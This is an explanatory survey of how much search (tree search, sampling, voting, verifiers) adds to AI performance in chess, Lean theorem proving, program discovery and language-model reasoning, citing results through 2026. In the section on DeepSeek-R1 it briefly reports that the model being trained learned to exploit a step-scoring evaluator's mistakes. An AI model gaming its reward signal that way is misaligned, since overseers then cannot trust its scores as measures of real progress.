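*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared AlphaZero and Leela with and without search in one tournament, and also tested them on 10,000 chess puzzles. "Evaluator only" means the program scores the position after each legal move and plays the move that scores best, so it still looks one half-move ahead.

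| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, evaluator only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, evaluator only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

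Searching with 400 simulations added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. Compared with the evaluator alone, it added 478 and 440 points. These gains are large for so few simulations, though both networks had trained on games played with search. Better training can also replace much of the search, since Leela's evaluator alone finished within 52 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

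### Grandmaster strength without search

The transformer in the table, similar to those behind language models, is an attempt to store in a network's weights what Stockfish finds by searching. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The network learned to predict these scores. In play, it estimates the winning chances after each legal move and chooses the move with the highest estimate.

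The network reached a rating of 2,895 in blitz games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In overwhelmingly won positions, it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them. So when its top five moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99%, the program used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them.

The same network was rated 2,299 against other programs on Lichess, almost 600 points below its rating against people. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. People often resign lost positions, while programs play on, so the network has to finish the win. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Finally, people on Lichess rarely play programs, so few games connect the two sets of ratings.

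The last explanation applies to Elo ratings in general, because the formula uses only differences, so adding 500 points to every player in a pool would change no prediction. The table shows that comparing ratings directly across pools can be badly misleading. It lists Stockfish, the transformer's teacher, at 2,711, below the 2,895 that the transformer earned against people. When both played in the same tournament, Stockfish finished 412 points ahead. Training had transferred much of what Stockfish's search finds, but far from all of it.

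Monroe and Chalmers, who train networks for Leela, achieved a higher rating than the transformer with about a thirtieth of its computation per move. Their largest network was rated 2,347, on a scale anchored to the transformer's 2,299, when it simply played the move its policy ranked highest. It was trained on 500 million games in which an earlier network searched 600 positions per move.

In one game, their network also recognised a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. It gave 92.8% to the only move that held the draw. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still judged the game an easy win for the stronger side. Searching deeper did not help, because its evaluator made the same mistake about every position inside the fortress.

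Even so, the strongest engines all search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) quotes ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela from an April 2026 list of computer engines. That gap implies an expected score of about 77% for Stockfish against Leela. The two engines now share much of their learned knowledge. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gains up to 44 points on its predecessor, and its network was trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network.

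*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple position that shows why Leela still needs search. White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but Leela's policy gives that move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the error to features inside the network that overweight a defensive concern about one of White's pawns. Searching one half-move ahead avoids the mistake, because the rules of chess score checkmate as a win without any evaluator.

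## How much has search added in theorem proving and program discovery?

A proof assistant such as Lean checks each step of a proof as soon as a program proposes it. If the policy suggests nonsense or the evaluator favours a hopeless line, the search only wastes time, because Lean rejects faulty proofs. In chess, by contrast, the rules determine the result only when the game ends, so an engine that misjudges a fortress keeps misjudging it however deep it searches.

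Without such a check, correct proofs are hard to tell from wrong ones. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a project in which Google DeepMind tried its models on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of 200 candidate solutions that the company graded, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct".

Lean checks a proof of the statement as typed, which may differ from the statement its writer meant. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, which has been proved, because the Lean version lacked a hypothesis. Test suites are weaker checkers, since a wrong program can pass every test in the suite.

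### One proof search in Lean

A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which replaces the current goal with simpler ones or closes it. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, give a small example: for natural numbers, if n ≤ m then n + k ≤ m + k. The starting state has one assumption, h, which says that n ≤ m, and one goal, n + k ≤ m + k. Suppose the policy proposes three tactics, and the evaluator estimates the chance of proving whatever each one leaves. (The induction comes from their example. The other two tactics and all the scores are made up.)

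| Tactic | Lean's response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Offer h as the proof | Error: h is a different statement | none |
| Drop h | Same goal, with no assumption | 0.5 |
| Induction on k | Two goals: the case k = 0, and the step from k to k + 1 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

Induction leaves two goals, and the search multiplies their scores because it has to prove both. The second tactic drops the assumption h, which Lean always allows, but the remaining goal is false whenever n is larger than m. The evaluator scored that goal too high, so the search explores it first. The tactics it tries there either fail or lead to goals that score close to zero, and the average for dropping h falls to, say, 0.2.

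The search then backtracks to the start and tries the induction. The case k = 0 is just h, so one tactic closes it. For the other goal, a library theorem removes the 1 from both sides, which leaves exactly the induction hypothesis. No goals are left, and Lean accepts the proof.

Lample and colleagues point out that mistakes are harder to recover from in theorem proving than in chess or Go. A prover that takes one bad step may spend much of its search budget on an unprovable goal. The number of possible tactics is also unlimited, so the prover can only sample some from its policy. But a prover has no opponent and no move to commit to, so it can keep one search tree for the whole attempt and return to any part of it.

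### GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced GPT-f, an OpenAI prover for Metamath, a proof language whose only rule is substitution. GPT-f's policy was a language model with about 700 million parameters. The program kept a queue of open goals, picked the one reached by the chain of tactics most probable under the policy, and sampled 32 tactics for it. Each extra step makes a chain less probable, so this search tended to explore broadly rather than deeply.

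With two attempts per theorem, GPT-f proved 42.9% of about 1,000 theorems that it had not trained on. With 32 attempts it proved 56.5%, sampling as many as 262,144 tactics for a single theorem. Going from two attempts to four added 4.4 percentage points, and going from 16 to 32 added 2.5.

Polu and Sutskever also trained an evaluator to predict whether the search would prove a goal, and used it to order the queue of goals. After two rounds of retraining, the system with the evaluator proved 47.2% of the theorems in four attempts. A version in which only the policy was retrained on the new proofs proved 43.2%.

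HyperTree Proof Search, from Meta, is closer to AlphaZero. It selects tactics much as AlphaZero selects moves, but follows all the resulting subgoals at once, so every simulation could end in a complete proof. A model trained only on existing proofs solved 55.8% of Metamath test theorems in eight attempts and 61.2% in 32. After also training on its own searches, it solved 65.6% in eight attempts and 72.4% in 32. In smaller training runs, removing the evaluator lowered the eight-attempt score from 57.4% to 52.2%.

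The same work includes a good test of how far search can take a model that has stopped learning. Lample and colleagues collected 160 mathematical identities, many from trigonometry, that were much harder than the model's training problems. With its weights fixed, the model never solved more than 36% of them. A model that kept training on its successful searches solved 91.3% with a similar number of attempts. Most of that gain came from learning, which post-hoc search leaves out.

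### AlphaProof and training at test time

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, applied the AlphaZero method to Lean on a far larger scale. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that a language model first turned about a million ordinary mathematics problems into 80 million Lean statements. A 3-billion-parameter network then learned by trying to prove or disprove them with a tree search. AlphaProof's evaluator estimates how many steps remain in the longest branch of the proof. When a tactic leaves several goals, the search favours the one that looks hardest.

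The table shows results on problems held out of training. A TPU is Google's AI chip, and the budgets are averages per problem.

| Budget | School competitions (miniF2F) | Past Olympiads, no geometry | Putnam (undergraduate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
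| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The first two rows use the same weights, so they measure latent capability. Searching 360 times as long added 10.5 points on the Olympiad problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems, or about 1.3 points per doubling. GPT-f gained an average of 3.4 points per doubling, though on easier theorems and from a much smaller starting budget.

Training made a larger difference than additional search. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations each. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

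When search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof trains further on that problem. Google's Gemini model writes variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations and lemmas that might help. Promising variants serve as starting points for more, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove them, updates its weights on the successes, and keeps retrying the original problem. This is expert iteration on a single problem, and although it uses inference compute, it changes the weights. The last two rows of the table therefore don't measure what the network could do before this extra training.

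Hubert and colleagues conclude that training on variants solves problems that search alone does not. The comparison is uneven, because the training used 50 or 500 TPU days, which is 100 or 1,000 times the largest search budget in the table. Plain search with that much computation would probably have solved some of the same problems.

AlphaProof's best-known result depended on this training. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, it proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that its systems solved one of the six problems in minutes. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points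 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

People also translated the problems into Lean by hand. Four of the problems required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof did not solve either of the combinatorics problems.

### The provers of 2025

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 dropped tree search. During training, a large language model broke theorems into lemmas, and a smaller prover filled in the proofs. The finished model writes an entire Lean proof at once, so the search is best-of-n with Lean as the checker. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that it solved 82.4% of miniF2F in 32 attempts and 88.9% in 8,192, a gain of 6.5 percentage points from 256 times as many attempts. Hubert and colleagues calculated that its published proofs covered only 5.3% of the Putnam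 problems in AlphaProof's test set. AlphaProof solved five times as many with two TPU-minutes per problem.

Seed-Prover, from ByteDance, tries to prove lemmas separately, keeps the proofs that Lean verifies, and revises the rest using Lean's error messages. On the hardest problems it also generates thousands of conjectures and may run for days. It proved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, one of them after the deadline. Its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

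Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, stayed closest to AlphaProof. It combines Monte Carlo tree search in Lean with a language model that reasons informally, and it reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. In January 2026 it produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728, starting from an argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature.

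Language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same level in 2025 without Lean. Each solved five of the six Olympiad problems within the contestants' time limits and wrote its proofs in ordinary English for people to grade. Google said its model considers several lines of thought in parallel, but neither company published the number of attempts or a comparison with the results of a single attempt. So a system can solve Olympiad problems without an exact checker, though it needs one to make thousands of attempts without people reading the failed ones.

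### Can the model do its own searching?

By 2026, the strongest general models could work in Lean with very little supporting software. Moalla and colleagues' program, h1, gives a model a file to edit, a few library search tools and Lean's error messages. When Lean rejects a submission, the model summarises what it has learned and continues. No outside procedure builds a search tree or divides the problem into lemmas. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench with one run per problem.

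More computation still helped. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 solved 66 of 100 research conjectures with known solutions when spending was capped at $25 per problem, and 73 when the cap was $150. One successful proof went through 1,123 rounds of revision. In a run that long, the model itself does much of the searching that a separate tree search used to do.

Moalla and colleagues compared this loop with AlphaProof Nexus, a newer Google DeepMind system, using the same model for both. Nexus evolves proof sketches, has language models rate them and runs several provers in parallel. On five open Erdős problems, Nexus succeeded 76% of the time at an average of $317 per success. Single long attempts by h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time at $121. On a sixth problem, Nexus found a proof, but h1 failed in all 16 of its attempts.

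*LEVER* (2026) has the opposite result. It searches over ways of splitting a theorem into subgoals, and with a budget of $3 per problem it solved 96.3% of 80 problems. An agent that used the same model in one continuous conversation solved 80.0%, but it reread its whole history at every turn, which added up to 42 million input tokens per problem. Moalla and colleagues found that such details matter a great deal. With the same model and the same $20 cap, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems and another simple loop solved 18. The explicit search in *LEVER* might therefore not beat a better-designed simple agent.

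General models also did well on open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of 492 conjectures with spending capped at $50 per conjecture, while AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9% at a similar cost. The two systems used different models, so the difference cannot be attributed to how they searched.

### Searching for programs

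The same approach suits programming because a computer can run each candidate program. To enter programming competitions, DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) used a language model to write up to a million programs for one problem. It ran them all on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99%. It then grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on new inputs, since programs that always give the same output are probably the same solution, and submitted one from each of the ten largest groups.

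In ten past contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode ranked on average within the top 54.3% of entrants. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) report in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that their best system solved 21.0% of validation problems with 1,000 samples per problem and 34.2% with a million, a gain of about 1.3 percentage points per doubling of the number of samples.

FunSearch looks for programs that construct mathematical objects. It starts with a simple program and a fixed scoring procedure, and repeats a short loop:

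1. The system picks a few of the best programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model writes a new program that tries to improve on them.
3. The scoring procedure runs the new program and measures the result.
4. If the program works, it joins the collection and may appear in later prompts.

The best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points in a grid with no three in a line. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest known before had 496. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) report in *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* that this took around a million sampled programs. The language model was fairly weak and had no special training for the problem, so much of the result was due to the search.

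AlphaEvolve runs a similar loop with stronger Gemini models, which can edit whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best, which came from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that thousands of samples are enough where FunSearch needed millions. A version that started from the original program every time did worse, so AlphaEvolve's results came partly from building on earlier successes, not only from the number of samples.

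### The mathematics results of 2026

OpenAI has published more about the search behind its Navier–Stokes proof than about its other mathematics results. In September 2026 its agents proved that solutions to the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, which settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents ran on an advanced, unreleased model. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started. They sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text), or about 13 million per agent. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

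Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. That fits the "millions of dollars" OpenAI executives told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

This was clearly a very large search, but how much it added is harder to say. OpenAI began the project partly because its new model was much better than the previous one, and it hasn't reported trying the same problem with one agent or a hundred. The agents might have needed all 130 billion tokens, or one agent might have found the main idea early. Without a smaller run to compare, we can infer little about latent capability from the size of the effort.

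OpenAI's October release, by contrast, contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, from about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. Most problems got a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute.

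A system given a single prompt could spend three hours of compute on one long chain of reasoning or on many parallel chains from which it picks the best. The published figures don't show which it did, so we can't yet credit these results to search on top of a model, though inference compute evidently played a part.

Checking was also less complete than for Navier–Stokes. The Xena Project (2026) found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion", Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release*.

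In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Within a week there was a 76,000-line version. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

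Lean's check establishes whether the proof is correct, but not how Claude found it. To credit the result to search, we would need figures like those for Navier–Stokes, showing how many attempts and agents there were and how much computation they used, and some idea of what Claude could do in one try. Alpöge's guidance also makes it harder to tell how much search contributed, because a mathematician who steers a model away from bad approaches is doing part of an evaluator's job.

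## How much has search added to language models?

Most questions people ask a language model have no equivalent of Lean to check the answers. A program can still generate a hundred answers, but picking out a correct one has often been harder than generating one.

In explicit search, an outside program draws several full or partial answers from a model, scores them and selects among them. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, do some of the searching themselves within a single response, so developers can't simply switch that search off.

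### Trained verifiers and majority votes

For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. They trained a GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained another model, an evaluator they called a verifier, to predict those labels. On a new problem, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one that the verifier rated highest.

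With this search, a model with 6 billion parameters scored slightly higher than one with 175 billion that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues therefore equated the gain with a 30-fold increase in model size. But writing 100 solutions with the small model and scoring them with another of the same size takes about seven times as much computation as writing one solution with the large model.

A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so the verifier may have been relying on fairly coarse clues. The share of problems solved rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

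Majority voting needs no evaluator. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions to each problem and returned the most common final answer. This raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2's score, which was much lower to begin with, rose from 4.1% to 7.3%.

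Voting works when the wrong answers are scattered enough that the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10%, a large enough vote will almost always be right. If one wrong answer comes up 35% of the time, extra votes make that answer more likely to win. Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that PaLM gave to the solution. This scored 74.1%, no better than counting votes equally, because PaLM gave its right and wrong solutions similar probabilities.

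### Correct answers that nobody picks

In 2024, Brown and colleagues sampled far more heavily, drawing up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They used 128 problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K, and compared coverage with the accuracy of choosing one answer by majority vote or with a reward model. The second row below gives the largest improvement any of these selection methods achieved.

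| | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82.9% | 98.4% |
| Accuracy after selection | 40.5% | 41.4% |

The additional 9,900 samples produced correct answers to about 20 more problems, and selection turned that into a gain of about one.

Coverage on problems like these also includes lucky guesses, because the test checks only the final answer. The tiny Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH problems on a single try. With 10,000 tries per problem, it reached the correct answer at least once on 57%, but many of those answers were presumably guesses. The problem seems smaller for better models. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's correct solutions to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in more than 90%.

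Coverage is much more useful where tests can check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% in one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts, at a time when the best single-attempt system fixed 43%. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one attempt with OpenAI's GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39. These figures assume that working tests already exist, but about 11% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results, and a programmer with a new bug may have no test for it.

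Better training soon overtook these gains. Two months after Brown and colleagues published their results, OpenAI announced o1, which scored 94.8% on MATH with one attempt per problem.

### What o1 gained from thinking longer

OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, against the computation spent on reinforcement learning and, separately, against the computation spent on thinking at test time. In both plots, accuracy rises smoothly with the logarithm of computation, so each further gain requires multiplying the computation.

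| Model | AIME 2024, one sample | Vote among 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Voting added 4 points to GPT-4o's score and 9 to o1's. With a learned scoring function ranking 1,000 samples, o1 reached 93%. The 65-point gap between single samples from GPT-4o and o1 reflects both new training and longer reasoning, and the two effects can't be separated using the table. The test-time curve is better evidence about the effect of longer reasoning because it compares o1 with itself. Explicit search helped less on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where voting raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

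OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the contestants' rules. The system wrote many programs for each problem and used tests and a learned scoring function to choose 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, while submitting 50 at random would have earned 156. When it was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal, with the contest's own grader doing the selecting instead of the system.

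### Is a long chain of reasoning search?

If search means generating and comparing several continuations before committing to one, some of what reasoning models write is clearly search. In one transcript, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model with published weights, squares both sides of an equation, works on the result, then writes "Wait, wait" and re-examines its steps. *o1 a technical primer* describes such behaviour as implicit search, which the model learns through reinforcement learning without any explicit search algorithm. Performance also rises with the amount of reasoning, much as a Go program's rating rises with the number of simulations.

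The case against counting a model's reasoning as search is that no program keeps a tree of alternatives or a score for each one. The model writes a single text, and its abandoned attempts stay in that text and influence what comes next. Much of the text also doesn't compare alternatives. A calculation with 40 steps takes more words than one with four, even if every step is right the first time. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* similarly argues that models now use more computation partly because they complete larger tasks.

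Both sides are partly right, because trying approaches and backtracking counts as search, but not every extra token does. Token counts therefore overstate how much a reasoning model searches. Anyone with access to a finished model can sample it 64 times and take a vote, but the habit of backtracking came mostly from further training. The step from GPT-4o to o1 is therefore poor evidence of how much search can add to a finished model.

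### o3 at two budgets

In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for most people but had been very hard for language models, with GPT-4o scoring 5%. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports results on 100 puzzles that were not public.

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
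|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $27 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |

The costs are estimates at $80 per million tokens, the price of a related model, o3-pro. ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle.

ARC Prize speculated that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, perhaps as AlphaZero does, with some evaluator guiding the search. The token counts support a simpler explanation for the difference between the two rows. Each sample averaged about 56,000 tokens at both budgets, so the extra compute went to more samples rather than longer reasoning. The 12-point gain therefore came from explicit search. This is 1.6 points per doubling, close to the 1.3 points per doubling that AlphaProof and AlphaCode gained at large budgets.

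The jump from 5% to 75.7% took only six samples, so it has a different explanation. OpenAI had trained this model on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Other methods could also solve many of the puzzles. Brute-force enumeration of simple programs had reached up to 50% years earlier, and an ensemble of low-compute competition entries could score 81% on another private set.

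The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and had less computation available. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. It scored below 3% at both settings on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

### Why tree search failed for DeepSeek-R1

After o1 appeared, several groups tried to reproduce it with Monte Carlo tree search. DeepSeek succeeded with something simpler. As DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, R1-Zero writes 16 answers to each training question, and fixed rules decide which are correct. Each answer then gets an advantage,

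A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation come from the 16 rewards. Suppose four answers are correct and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes the former more likely and the latter less likely.

The accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew longer, and it began to reconsider its steps without being taught to. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length late in training, both length and accuracy jumped.

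DeepSeek had tried two more elaborate methods early in the project, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises why it gave them up. One was a process reward model, an evaluator that scores each step of a solution. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit the evaluator's mistakes, and retraining the evaluator added work.

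DeepSeek had trouble applying tree search to language because a text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game. It limited how many continuations the search could try at each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed an evaluator to judge unfinished reasoning, and DeepSeek could not train one good enough for the model to improve round after round the way AlphaGo Zero did.

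AlphaProof avoided most of this because Lean divides a proof into tactics and rejects the invalid ones. DeepSeek's experience shows how much tree search depends on such help. But it is one team's account of early attempts, and others have since made progress. *DeepSearch* (2025) runs Monte Carlo tree search during reinforcement learning and defines a step simply as 256 tokens. In its tests, longer steps made the search less likely to find a correct solution.

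In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also searched without relying on a natural definition of a step. They trained an evaluator on 2.5 million pieces of reasoning to predict whether an unfinished solution would end in the right answer. With a budget of four, for example, the search generates four openings of up to 4,096 tokens, keeps the two that the evaluator rated highest, continues each in two ways, and repeats until the solutions are complete. It then chooses the final answer by a vote among the solutions, weighted by the evaluator's scores.

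The test used 120 problems from four mathematics competitions and a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Every method below except the single attempt was allowed 256 generations per problem.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 19.4% |
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the evaluator | 43.2% |
| Value-guided search with weighted vote | 45.7% |

Plain voting supplied about 20 of the 26 points. Using the evaluator to steer the search, instead of only to weight the finished answers, added 2.5 points, or three problems. That is not much more than the uncertainty in the scores. The quality of the evaluator also mattered. The same search scored 40.2% when steered by an existing process reward model, barely above a plain vote.

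With a 14-billion-parameter model and a budget of 64, value-guided search scored 61.0% and majority voting scored 59.6%. Search brought the model level with a single attempt by the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, but voting alone closed most of the gap. On one of the four competitions, voting beat search by 7 points.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

R1-Zero's training resembles the expert iteration that took AlphaGo Zero from random moves to superhuman play. Researchers disagree about whether language models gain new abilities this way or just become more reliable at what they could already do.

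*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in a given number of tries, before and after reinforcement learning. With one try per problem, the trained models solved more problems. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark in the study. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. In another comparison, the trained model led by almost 30 points with one try but lost that lead as the number of tries grew.

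The training rule may explain why the curves cross. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, there is a 72% chance that none of 16 samples is correct. All 16 then get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the model. If this lowers its chance of solving the hard problem from 2% to 0.1%, its single-try score hardly changes, but its chance of solving that problem within 256 tries falls from 99% to 23%. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2021, when further training on the same solutions kept improving GPT-3's single-try score but soon reduced its coverage at 100 tries.

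Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes the base model's existing solutions more likely and does not teach new ones. The base models could also plausibly have written the trained models' solutions. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, did extend coverage.

Guessing could explain part of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, so guessing was not the main reason for its success there. On AIME, it had at least one valid solution to five of six, but six problems are too few to show whether guessing was the main reason.

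Yue and colleagues' evidence is convincing for the models they studied, most of them small and trained on school and competition problems. It is weaker evidence about the much longer training of current models, and they suggest that more training and interaction with an environment might give a different result. A model can also have lower coverage at 256 tries without having lost an ability, since a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem will usually solve it at least once in a thousand tries.

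*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers a partial reply. Its method finds problems at the edge of a model's coverage, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Coverage at 256 tries exceeded the base model's in three model families. But the new reasoning patterns came from the teacher, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation and doesn't show that a model can discover such patterns alone.

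Theorem proving is a better counterexample. Meta's HyperTree prover solved far more of a set of hard identities when it kept training on its own successful proofs than when it searched with fixed weights. Reinforcement learning can evidently extend what a model solves within a realistic budget, at least when the model can already barely solve some of the problems.

If Yue and colleagues are right about most reasoning training, much of what the trained models do in one try was already latent in their base models. Anyone with a good checker and a few hundred samples could have obtained it.

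### Budgets that nobody has tested

Most published comparisons of parallel attempts are far smaller than OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a budget among parallel attempts helped most on medical and general-knowledge questions and least on tasks where a model works in a persistent computing environment. There, one attempt may need most of the budget to make any progress.

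METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, points out that a score at one fixed budget is enough if performance levels off early, but less useful if performance keeps rising at high spending. Noam Brown, the poker researcher now at OpenAI, goes further and argues that nobody knows the best performance current models can reach, because finding out would cost too much.

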